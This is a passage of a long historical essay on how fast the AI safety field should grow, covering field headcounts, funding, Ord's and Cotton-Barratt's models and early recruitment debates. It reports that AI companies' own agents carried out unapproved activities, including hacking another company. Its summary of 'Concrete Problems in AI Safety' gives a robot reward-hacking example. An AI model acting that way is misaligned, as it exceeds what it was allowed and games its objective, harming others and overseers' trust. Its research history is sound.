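# How fast should AI safety grow? Changing views in the field, 2014 to 2026

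## What growing the AI safety field means and how its size is counted

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including existential risk, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations that do this work, in technical research or in policy. Since 2014 they have disagreed about how quickly the field should take in new people, money and public attention. Much of the argument is about field-building, which is work meant to enlarge or improve the field, such as courses, fellowships, shared offices, grants and recruitment.

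### Employers and funders

Most of the jobs are at four kinds of employer. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR do research outside the companies that build AI. Universities host groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The AI companies, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own safety teams, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test models or write rules for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of these government bodies, is the largest employer in the list of organisations used for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), with an estimated 50 technical staff and 25 policy staff.

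Much of the early money and many of the early recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and effort. EA had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members in 2021, of whom 450 worked on AI safety, according to figures collected in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022). The movement's best-known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is backed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its grants can be very large for so small a field. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* puts its support for one policy centre at Georgetown University at over $100 million.

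Other money comes from the investor Jaan Tallinn, employees of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the wealth of all these funders depends heavily on the value of AI companies. If valuations crashed, the field's income could fall too, regardless of what the field needed at the time.

### Four things that can grow

A call to "grow the field" can mean more people, more money, more public attention or a lower bar for entry, and one of these often happens without the others.

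Funding can grow faster than staff numbers, as it has at Resolution, a new research organisation. Resolution combines theory with automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work of making other AI systems safe, and it argues that this requires a big organisation with a lot of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving when it had nearly 30 staff. Some of them joined through a merger with Timaeus, an existing research group, so they were not new to the field. A donor could support this kind of growth and still think that a drive to recruit more people into the field would be wasteful.

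China has the opposite shortage. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found almost no independent organisations with money to hire them. The article attributes the gap to charity law, which requires independent organisations to register and accept government supervision, rather than to a lack of interest or billionaires.

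Public attention can rise without any effort by field-builders. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts how a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026, shortly after AI companies had disclosed that their own agents had carried out unapproved activities, including hacking another company. The debate surged, and company heads called for a slowdown. Organised support was much smaller than the news coverage suggested. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and argues that the field may need a broader base to get what it wants. That base would consist of supporters and voters, few of whom would ever do safety research.

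The bar for entry is the standard that employers, funders and training programmes set for the people they accept. It differs from a barrier to entry, which is an obstacle that keeps capable people out, such as the price of computing power or the lack of a good textbook. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* lists "lowering barriers to entry" among the nonprofit's aims, alongside expanding the research community. An organisation can pursue both aims without lowering the bar. But a programme that doubles its places in a year, with the same pool of applicants, will usually have to accept people it would have rejected before.

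People in the debate combine these four in different ways. Someone who fears that weak research will crowd out good research may want more money for proven groups and stricter standards for newcomers. A campaigner for regulation may want millions of sympathisers and have no opinion about how many researchers a laboratory should hire.

### The counts of 2022 and 2025

Of the four, only the number of people has a running estimate that participants in the debate regularly cite. It is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work 20 hours a week count as one. Stephen McAleese counted about 400 FTEs in 2022 (300 technical and 100 non-technical) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 technical and 500 non-technical). Non-technical work here covers policy, governance and advocacy.

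For 2022, McAleese listed organisations, estimated the number of full-time researchers at each from staff pages, publications and inquiries, and added a group of about 80 independent researchers, students and trainees. His unrounded estimates were 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). For 2025, he found organisations partly with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, then estimated staff numbers himself from their websites. The head of a training programme also shared data on organisations.

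To measure growth, McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the estimated technical FTEs for each year from 2010 to 2025. The curve rises 21% a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.21). The two technical totals alone give a faster rate, because going from 300 to 600 in three years is a doubling time of three years, or growth of about 26% a year (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26).

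Part of the gap comes from how the 2025 model estimates past staff numbers. It assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero, which gave a higher growth rate of 28%.

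The end points have a different weakness, because the two lists cover different groups. The 2025 technical list has no row for independent researchers, who made up 80 of the 277 counted in 2022. On the policy side, the 2025 list includes ten organizations founded before 2022 that the earlier list did not name, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. These ten account for 107 FTEs, so some of the apparent growth comes from better coverage. The table shows how much the growth rate depends on which figures one compares.

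| Comparison | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to technical FTEs, 2010 to 2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Technical totals, rounded (300 to 600) | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Technical totals, unrounded (277 to 604) | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Technical totals without the 2022 independents (197 to 604) | 45% | 1.9 years |
| All FTEs, rounded (400 to 1,100) | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Non-technical totals, rounded (100 to 500) | 71% | 1.3 years |

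The last row is the least trustworthy of the six, and it is far above the roughly 30% that McAleese himself gives for policy organisations and their staff. A fair reading of his data is that the technical field grew by 20% to 30% a year, but these lists don't support a more exact figure.

His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below his later count of 604, which he had corrected from 620. The field may have grown faster than expected, but including more organisations in the later count would produce the same error even without extra growth.

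### Who is missing, and who should not be there

Readers criticised the 2025 count as both too high and too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that McAleese really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". The count leaves out many academics who work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese accepted the point about labels. The researcher also found Chinese groups notably absent and estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. The Chinese gap is hard to close by searching for safety organisations, because independent ones can hardly raise money in China, according to ChinaTalk.

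Counts of policy staff are more likely to be too high than too low. The list has 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A member of the centre's staff replied that its work ranges across ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of it relates to the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese answered that he had guessed the relevant share at each organisation and might have guessed too high. He had received a similar complaint in 2022, when a reader told him that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had "well under 10" researchers focused on safety. He kept the figure at 10, and the 2025 list has 20.

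The readers who expected more undercounting than overcounting are probably right about technical research, where the count could be missing many academics. For policy, it is unclear whether the count is too high or too low, because the figure of 500 depends heavily on whether the field includes regulators such as the European AI Office, which the list enters at 50.

Estimates for a single year can also vary widely with the method used. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) calculated the number in three ways. For technical research, the three averages were 196, 267 and 580, the highest coming from a method intended to include relevant work across academic computer science. Hilton combined the results into an estimate of about 400 FTEs for technical and policy work together,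 with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, excluding people still in training. He also estimated, with high uncertainty, that around 800 more worked in complementary roles. His previous figure had been 300, and he warned that the rise to 400 reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers.

Publication counts cover an even broader field. A Georgetown study, reported by Semafor, counted safety research that went beyond existential risk. It found that safety made up only 2% of AI research, but that was still some 30,000 papers over five years, more than a few hundred people could have written. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, growing about 32% a year or slightly more. That is close to the 28% that McAleese's 2022 model gave for technical researchers, but the papers came from a much larger and more loosely defined group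 of people.

### A partial count for 2026

There seems to be no count of the whole field for 2026. The closest is a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, reported in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). The companies declined to give staff numbers, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic, out of more than 11,000 employees across the four companies. The figure of 373 also appears in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

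McAleese lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic for 2025 and 105 across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including policy staff. Glass.ai's estimate six months later was more than three times as high because it looked for a wider range of work, including security and the prevention of harm to users' mental health, and included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. All three companies still called the estimate too low, but none offered its own figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If so, there is no clear line between safety staff and other staff at such a company, and the same person could count as one FTE, a fraction of one or none.

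### From headcount to output

People count the field to learn how much another person would add. McAleese gave this reason in 2022, arguing that extra work is more valuable in more neglected areas. A reader of Hilton's estimate of 400 asked whether that number should grow to 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed a minimum, judging by the resources that comparable technical problems had needed. Growing at 21% a year, a field of 1,100 would take a little over five years to reach 3,000.

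In 2022 McAleese used Lotka's law, an empirical rule about how unevenly researchers publish, to consider whether three times as many people would do three times as much work. Under the law, the number of authors who write *X* articles is *C*/*X*^*n*, where *C* is the number who write exactly one and *n* is a constant. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, fitted *n* = 2.3. If *C* is 80, then 80 people write one post, about 16 write two and about 6 write three. If *C* doubles, each group doubles in size, so total output also doubles.

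The result follows from the formula only if *n* stays the same, meaning that newcomers are divided between prolific and occasional authors in the same proportions as existing researchers. People who oppose fast growth reject this assumption because they expect later recruits to be weaker on average, or to need so much supervision that experienced researchers produce less. McAleese also cautioned that more posts may not mean faster progress unless the large problems can be split into parts for separate teams to work on. An FTE count cannot settle the dispute about newcomers, because it gives a new graduate the same weight as the founder of a research programme.

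## 2014 to 2016: the case for a small and carefully chosen field

People worried about the downsides of fast growth well before anyone measured the field's size. In 2014 only a few small institutes worked on AI safety, and most people who took the risk seriously expected to have decades to prepare. The main writers of the period wanted the field to grow, and some thought an hour spent growing it could be worth many hours of research. But they expected the first recruits and donors to shape the field for a long time, so they cared a great deal about who those people were.

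### Ord's model of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when an hour of work does the most good. He separated direct work on a particular risk, such as research on how to control an AI system, from work that leaves people better equipped to do direct work later. He gave five considerations for deciding which should come first.

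One reason to wait is nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form or how to prevent it. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She could have achieved more by working later, with better information.

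The other four considerations favour an early start. Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, and an earlier correction saves more. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, a better-run organisation or a lower risk that the movement collapses. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money, raising funds or persuading other people to join. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper. If a problem needs a long chain of discoveries, adding many researchers at the end may not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

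His largest estimate was for the effect of early movement building, an hour of which, he wrote, "could very well produce a hundred extra hours of labour" later. He expected the movement to grow by 10% a year or more until it had reached the people who were easiest to interest, and then level off.

Ord's figure of a hundred hours fits the period he had in mind, though he did not derive it. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers. Ord inferred that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. If the effect of an early hour grows at the same rate as the movement, it reaches a hundred hours after 25 years of growth at about 20% a year, or after 35 years at about 14%. After ten years at 20%, it reaches only six hours. The case for putting growth first therefore depends heavily on having decades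 left, and many people's timelines (their estimates of when AI will reach a given level) later became much shorter.

Ord also warned that recruiting at full speed could change a movement's core values, make it more likely to collapse, or lower its signal-to-noise ratio (he wrote "increasing the signal to noise ratio", but must have meant lowering it). He did not estimate how large these harms might be, and wrote only that people would have to balance them against the benefits of growing sooner.

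He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, then shifting towards research on specific risks in the decades after that. Money, political influence and committed supporters stay useful whichever risk turns out to matter most, so nearsightedness affects them less. He thought specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might produce ten times as much value. He called both figures "quite plausible" but offered no data for either.

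Ord allowed some exceptions for early research, which could show whether a risk was credible, earn the subject some academic respect, and keep donors and supporters interested. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord also posted the essay, went further and argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. If that is right, the quality of the early research partly determines who joins, and spending time on recruitment instead of research may bring in the wrong people.

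### Bostrom and MIRI on whom to recruit

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), arrived at similar priorities in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than humans. In the final chapter (chapter 15), he looked for work that was urgent, that would help across a wide range of scenarios, and on which a little extra effort could make a large difference. His two broad aims were strategic analysis and building a "well-constituted support base that takes the future seriously". Katja Grace (2015) explained in *Superintelligence 29*, the last instalment of an online reading group on the book, that the people in this support base could respond to new information as it arose.

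Bostrom said more than Ord about selection. He wanted donors who understood existential risk and could judge between ways of reducing it, and he wanted them early because they might shape the field's culture before people with more selfish motives established themselves. He wrote that the focus at the start should be to "recruit the right kinds of people into the field". He meant people who genuinely cared about safety and wanted to find the truth, and he thought it could be worth giving up some short-term technical progress to get them.

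Part of his reason was that such people would probably attract others like themselves. If recruits always resembled whoever recruited them and everyone recruited at the same rate, the share of careful people would stay constant as the field grew, and the effect of poor early selection would never fade. A field in which only five of the first ten members were careful would still be half careful when it was a hundred times larger. Real fields also recruit through jobs, courses and news coverage, which weakens the link between early and later members, so the argument is strongest while a field is small enough to grow by personal contact.

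Bostrom also worried that people might not act on unwelcome findings. In his example, a project has spent millions of dollars and years of work on a prototype AI when someone discovers that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He much preferred a developer that would reliably abandon the prototype, but he admitted that it was hard to build institutions willing to do so based on uncertain arguments. A cautious project could still have broad support. In the previous chapter he had pointed out that a project could in principle have all of humanity as its sponsors and employ a single scientist.

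Some AI researchers thought it was too early to recruit anyone. Grace quoted an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared work on hostile AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the danger might be hundreds of years away and he didn't know how to work on it productively. A member of the reading group found this extreme form of the nearsightedness argument somewhat reasonable for technical work, but replied that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, while the moment when safety research became possible might not be obvious and might come too late.

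A short essay in Edge's collection *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) argued for boosting the "tiny but burgeoning" field early, partly to begin making progress and partly to have top minds already in place. Recruitment from mainstream AI research became easier after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

The strictest standard from these years came from the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) described the people it would need to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe and beneficial by design. They would have the mathematical ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and would also be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, deeply committed to reducing AI risk and unusually rational.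 He wrote that the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0".

He therefore proposed that the institute create such people. It would find candidates with enough mathematical ability, because he thought this was the hardest quality to teach, and train them in AI risk and rationality. It would concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of those, and try them out for three months before picking the best for the team.

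Some of these demands had little to do with research quality. Muehlhauser expected most of the work to concern the design of AI itself, and this work could become more dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. An employee who left for Google or a hedge fund would take that knowledge with them. A group that publishes everything has less reason to worry about departures, so this argument for strict selection at MIRI doesn't automatically apply to the rest of the field.

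Commenters on the post raised other objections. One doubted that contest results could identify people who were also altruistic and rational, and noted that fewer than 500 medallists a year would be available. Another feared that a team with only one philosophically minded member would have nobody to catch that person's mistakes. A third warned that students recruited at that age would need at least five to ten more years before they could do basic research. Someone replied "Yes. So?" and argued that the institute could use the time to interest them in rationality and existential risk. With decades to go, a ten-year training delay seemed minor.

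The post is good evidence of how selective MIRI meant to be about one team, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. In the same post, Muehlhauser wanted MIRI itself to become larger and more effective, and he listed better fundraising as one way to do this.

### Why a movement might limit its own growth

By 2015 the wider effective altruism movement was having a similar debate about itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) models each person as having a level of awareness of a movement and an inclination for or against it. Publicity raises awareness, while what he calls advocacy improves inclination. The two can conflict, because a provocative campaign may tell many people about a movement and leave them disliking it.

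Whether awareness or inclination matters more depends on where growth will stop. If a movement has a fixed maximum size, or if nearly everyone who learns about it will join, it should concentrate on awareness. If it could level off at very different sizes depending on its reputation, it should take more care over inclination and avoid controversy. Cotton-Barratt estimated that effective altruism probably had low thousands of people in 2015 and thought it could reach millions within 20 to 50 years. With so much potential growth at stake, he preferred to protect its reputation even if that meant slower publicity.

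The paper supports early growth as firmly as Ord's essay does. Cotton-Barratt thought that an activity's effect on a young movement's growth might matter even more than its direct effect, while mature movements should usually prefer direct work. He made a partial exception for areas that looked promising but had no track record, a description that fits AI safety in 2015 well. In such areas, direct work that proved something useful could be done might be one of the best ways to attract people. He admitted that some of his numerical estimates were "basically pulled out of my head", and one reader of the drafts doubted that the movement could become very large.

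At a conference in San Francisco the same year, Rob Wiblin (2015) presented the best case he could make against movement growth, including its risks and the resources needed to recruit new members. Cotton-Barratt came to think he had missed something important. In a foreword from November 2017, he wrote that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and that extra effort within an area brings diminishing returns, so doubling a movement's size might add much less than double the value. A community might do best to bring in nearly everyone who has a lot to offer and limit the number of others, who could make it harder for that core to coordinate. For some problems, that could mean quite a small community.

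Coordination can become much harder as a group grows, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of people. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 people form 190 pairs and 200 people form 19,900. Organisations avoid most of these links by dividing into teams, so coordination work grows more slowly. The problem is worse when the work is hard to divide, as early AI safety research may have been, because nobody had yet agreed on what its separate parts were.

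### The objection from early AI

Ord's plan assumed that most of the risk lay decades away. Within two days after the essay appeared on the forum, a commenter asked whether 25 to 35 years was really a long time. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research would happen after the first 20, then people working now would do a much larger share of the research if AI arrived in 10.

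*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this idea. It assumes we don't know how hard the problem is. If solving it might take ten researcher-years or ten million, each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same chance of success. The chance then rises with the logarithm of total effort *x*, so one extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. Work is therefore most valuable in scenarios where little other work will happen.

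He compared scenarios in which AI comes "soon" (S), within 20 years, with scenarios in which it comes "later" (L), 20 to 70 years away. The relative value of extra work on the two is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant present work will be, and *r* is the total work people will do on the problem before they need a solution. Researchers at FHI gave eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others. The table also includes *h*, the work done up to 2015, which appears in a second model.

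| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work by the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on the early scenario is worth about three times as much as an extra hour on the later one, even though early AI is much less likely. This model leaves out growth because it assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work others do.

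The second model assumes the opposite, that work on each problem attracts more work, so a 1% addition to everything done so far leaves the total 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the comparison depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

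Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in different directions and thought the truth lay between them. He concluded that neither scenario was worth orders of magnitude more than the other, and that the field should perhaps give early AI more attention. The estimates vary too widely to support a firmer conclusion. With the probability ratio held at its median, varying the other two estimates across their ranges moves the first model's answer from about 0.15 to about 20.

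He also expected neglect for a psychological reason. Even if someone is right to give early AI a 1% chance, the work will look foolish afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases, and few people want to risk 20 years of their lives on that. But he worried that a field that seemed too confident of early AI would lose credibility when it failed to arrive.

Cotton-Barratt differed from Ord in emphasis. He agreed that if AI comes later, present work is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work. But if AI comes within 20 years, neither a recruitment effort that takes decades to pay off nor a patient search for ideal candidates contributes much. Ord has since accepted part of this point. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he counts the present neglect of safety work as a reason to do direct work now, although he still thinks that people undervalue slower projects such as founding a field.

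### How much dilution would make slow growth better?

None of these writers calculated how harmful fast growth would have to be before slower growth became the better choice. The following illustrative example starts with 100 people and compares growth of 40% a year with growth of 20%, which is close to the rate McAleese's fitted curve gives for technical researchers.

After ten years the slower field has 619 people (100 × 1.2^10) and the faster one has 2,893 (100 × 1.4^10), which is 4.7 times as many. If the average person in the slower field has a value of 1, the faster field has the larger total value unless dilution lowers its average below 0.21 (619/2,893), a loss of about 79%.

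That is a very demanding condition. Suppose that the faster field contains all 619 people whom the slower one would have recruited, plus 2,274 others. If the others contribute nothing and do no harm, the two totals are equal. Slower growth therefore comes out ahead only if the extra people do more harm than good, because they take up good researchers' time, draw money away from them, change the field's aims or damage its reputation. If each extra person reduces the total by a tenth of what an original member produces, the faster field's total falls to 392, well below the slower field's 619. The case for slower growth therefore depends more on the warnings about core values and coordination than on a fear of mediocre recruits.

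Collapse differs because it can destroy the contributions of good and bad recruits alike. If fast growth also halved average value, a 57% chance of total collapse would cancel its remaining advantage.

A ceiling on size changes the answer much more. Suppose only 1,000 suitable people exist, or the available money and supervision can support only that many. The faster field reaches the limit in its seventh year and stops growing. By year ten the slower field has 619 people, so a 38% fall in average value is now enough to make slower growth better. The slower field also reaches 1,000 in year 13. From then on the fields are the same size, so any lasting loss of quality makes the faster one less valuable.

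Final size doesn't measure the work that a larger field does during the decade, so the last two rows of the table give total person-years over that period, assuming continuous growth.

| Measure after ten years | Growth of 20% | Growth of 40% | Fall in average value above which slower growth wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final size, no ceiling | 619 | 2,893 | 79% |
| Final size, ceiling of 1,000 | 619 | 1,000 | 38% |
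| Final size, ceiling of 600 | 600 | 600 | Any fall |
| Person-years, no ceiling | 2,850 | 8,300 | 66% |
| Person-years, ceiling of 1,000 | 2,850 | 5,830 | 51% |

Because of the ceiling, the best speed of growth also depends on timelines. A field that starts with 100 people and has room for 10,000 reaches that limit in about 25 years at 20% growth a year, or in about 14 years at 40%. Someone who expects to need the field at full strength in 25 to 35 years, as Ord did, can be selective and grow slowly with little loss of final size. For someone who expects to need it in ten years, neither growth rate reaches the limit in time, and being selective leaves the field much smaller. A selective strategy could therefore have been reasonable in 2014 and become a mistake later if timelines shortened, even if the harm done by weak recruits stayed the same.

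### The question reopened in 2026

On 16 January 2026, Toby Tremlett highlighted Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which normally features posts from the previous few weeks. He asked whether the community had allocated its resources correctly since the essay appeared, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise, size and cohesion. Readers could vote in a poll on the claim that "we should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research".

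Three people explained their answers. One was wary of second-guessing a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems. This person also thought other work had repeatedly drawn people and money away from promising efforts at growth. Another pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good, as a model for recruitment. The third thought people who expect AI very soon had more influence on the discussion than their arguments justified.

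Three comments are too few to show whether Ord's advice was right, and the question covered all of effective altruism. The poll also offered growth only as an alternative to research, so readers who wanted a larger field with a higher bar for entry could not choose that. The AI safety field seems to have done more early research than Ord recommended. Technical researchers made up three-quarters of McAleese's count for 2022, only eight years into Ord's schedule, although McAleese did not set out to count field-builders.

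## 2015 to 2019: entry into machine learning and the shortage of mentors

In mid-2014, fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This estimate comes from *An Astounding Year* (2015) by Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director. Over the following twelve months, he wrote, famous scientists and investors took up the subject and dozens of research teams won grants. The number of people who could train newcomers grew more slowly, and this became one of the main arguments for keeping the field's growth slow.

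### The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came, including AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. According to FLI's *AI conference* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so that people would speak candidly. They did not make the event public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

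Soares arrived expecting to argue with people who denied that very capable machines posed a serious risk, but found rapid agreement. Ariel Conn (2015) recounts in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, that by the end nearly everyone had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands more people signed later. The letter's wording was broad enough for a researcher to sign without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Soares also had a reason to describe the mood warmly, since MIRI's summer fundraiser opened the day after his post.

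Almost immediately afterwards, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Nearly 300 applicants competed in the first round. In July, FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million and kept $4 million of Musk's gift for later, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

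Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the $7 million. Its staff thought FLI would not have enough money to fund every promising proposal, and they feared that rejected applicants would lose interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the programme as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new centre on AI strategy, and the other 36 teams received an average of about $150,000 each, spread over up to three years. Grants this small suit professors who already have laboratories and students. FLI was in effect relying on supervisors from an established discipline, which was much quicker than training its own.

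Some signs suggested that the field could not yet absorb much more funding. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's poll of reviewers had implied. Some strong teams from leading institutions then withdrew, perhaps because FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. These withdrawals may partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was behind most recent progress in AI.

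### A research agenda for machine learning

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had helped review the applications. A year later he co-wrote the paper that connected safety to deep learning, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It set out five research problems in machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. All five concerned accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The paper grouped the problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

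| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer specifies the wrong goal | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| The designer specifies the wrong goal | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Checking against the right goal costs too much | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
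| The system behaves badly while learning | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The system meets conditions unlike its training | Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

The discussion of side effects shows how a general worry became technical work. A designer could penalise a robot for any change to a room from its starting state, but the robot would then resist changes that other people made. A better method compares the room with what it would have looked like if the robot had done nothing. That also has problems, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. A doctoral student could try to improve on these methods with ordinary ML tools.

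"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested experiments, including training a speech recogniser to give reliable estimates of its own accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) deliberately avoided superintelligence, stating that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. Chris Olah, who worked with Amodei at Google Brain, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). Amodei explained in an interview, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), that he had found the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought-provoking, but believed that ML researchers should for now study existing kinds of system.

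This approach suited an audience that was still sceptical. At four White House symposia in 2016, Conn heard researchers insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. The same researchers then described their work on control, transparency and bias, which also mattered for advanced AI.

*Concrete Problems* made it easier to enter AI safety. Newcomers still had to do good ML research, but they no longer had to accept a forecast about superintelligence first. This also gave the field less control over recruits' motives. Bostrom had advised in 2014 that the first recruits should genuinely care about safety, and someone who joins because a robustness problem is interesting may leave for a more interesting one. Motives matter less if Amodei and colleagues were right to expect their kind of research to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. That depends on whether the failures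 of present systems resemble those of much more capable ones, which nobody could test in 2016.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the framework as commonly cited and compares three of its problems with real cases to find what such frameworks miss.

### Attention won, and a new laboratory

Bostrom said in a later interview, published by Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, that *Superintelligence* had achieved its aim of bringing attention to the risk. He thought that the field no longer needed more concern, and that the goal now was to expand technical research and "recruit some really bright researchers".

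He also wanted the people who built AI and the people who worked on its safety to become a single community. If developers felt vilified, they might unite and deny any risk. This gave him a reason to be careful about publicity even after it had worked.

OpenAI, which launched as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, was an early attempt to combine building advanced AI with studying its dangers. Its founders included Musk and the investor Sam Altman. Both had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, and Altman had called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Concern about AI risk helped lead to OpenAI's founding, though the founders also wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared.

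The new laboratory offered safety researchers jobs close to the most advanced systems. John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, already worked there when the paper appeared, and Amodei joined within weeks. The founding also showed that choosing carefully whom to train and fund does not control who reads a bestselling book and acts on it. Critics later charged that safety work had sped up AI development.

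### The fidelity model

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) stated worries about publicity in a more general form. It ranked ways of communicating by how much of the original idea survives. A message whispered from player to player in the children's game of telephone comes out garbled, whereas a forwarded email would reach the last player intact. Vaughan worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's growth.

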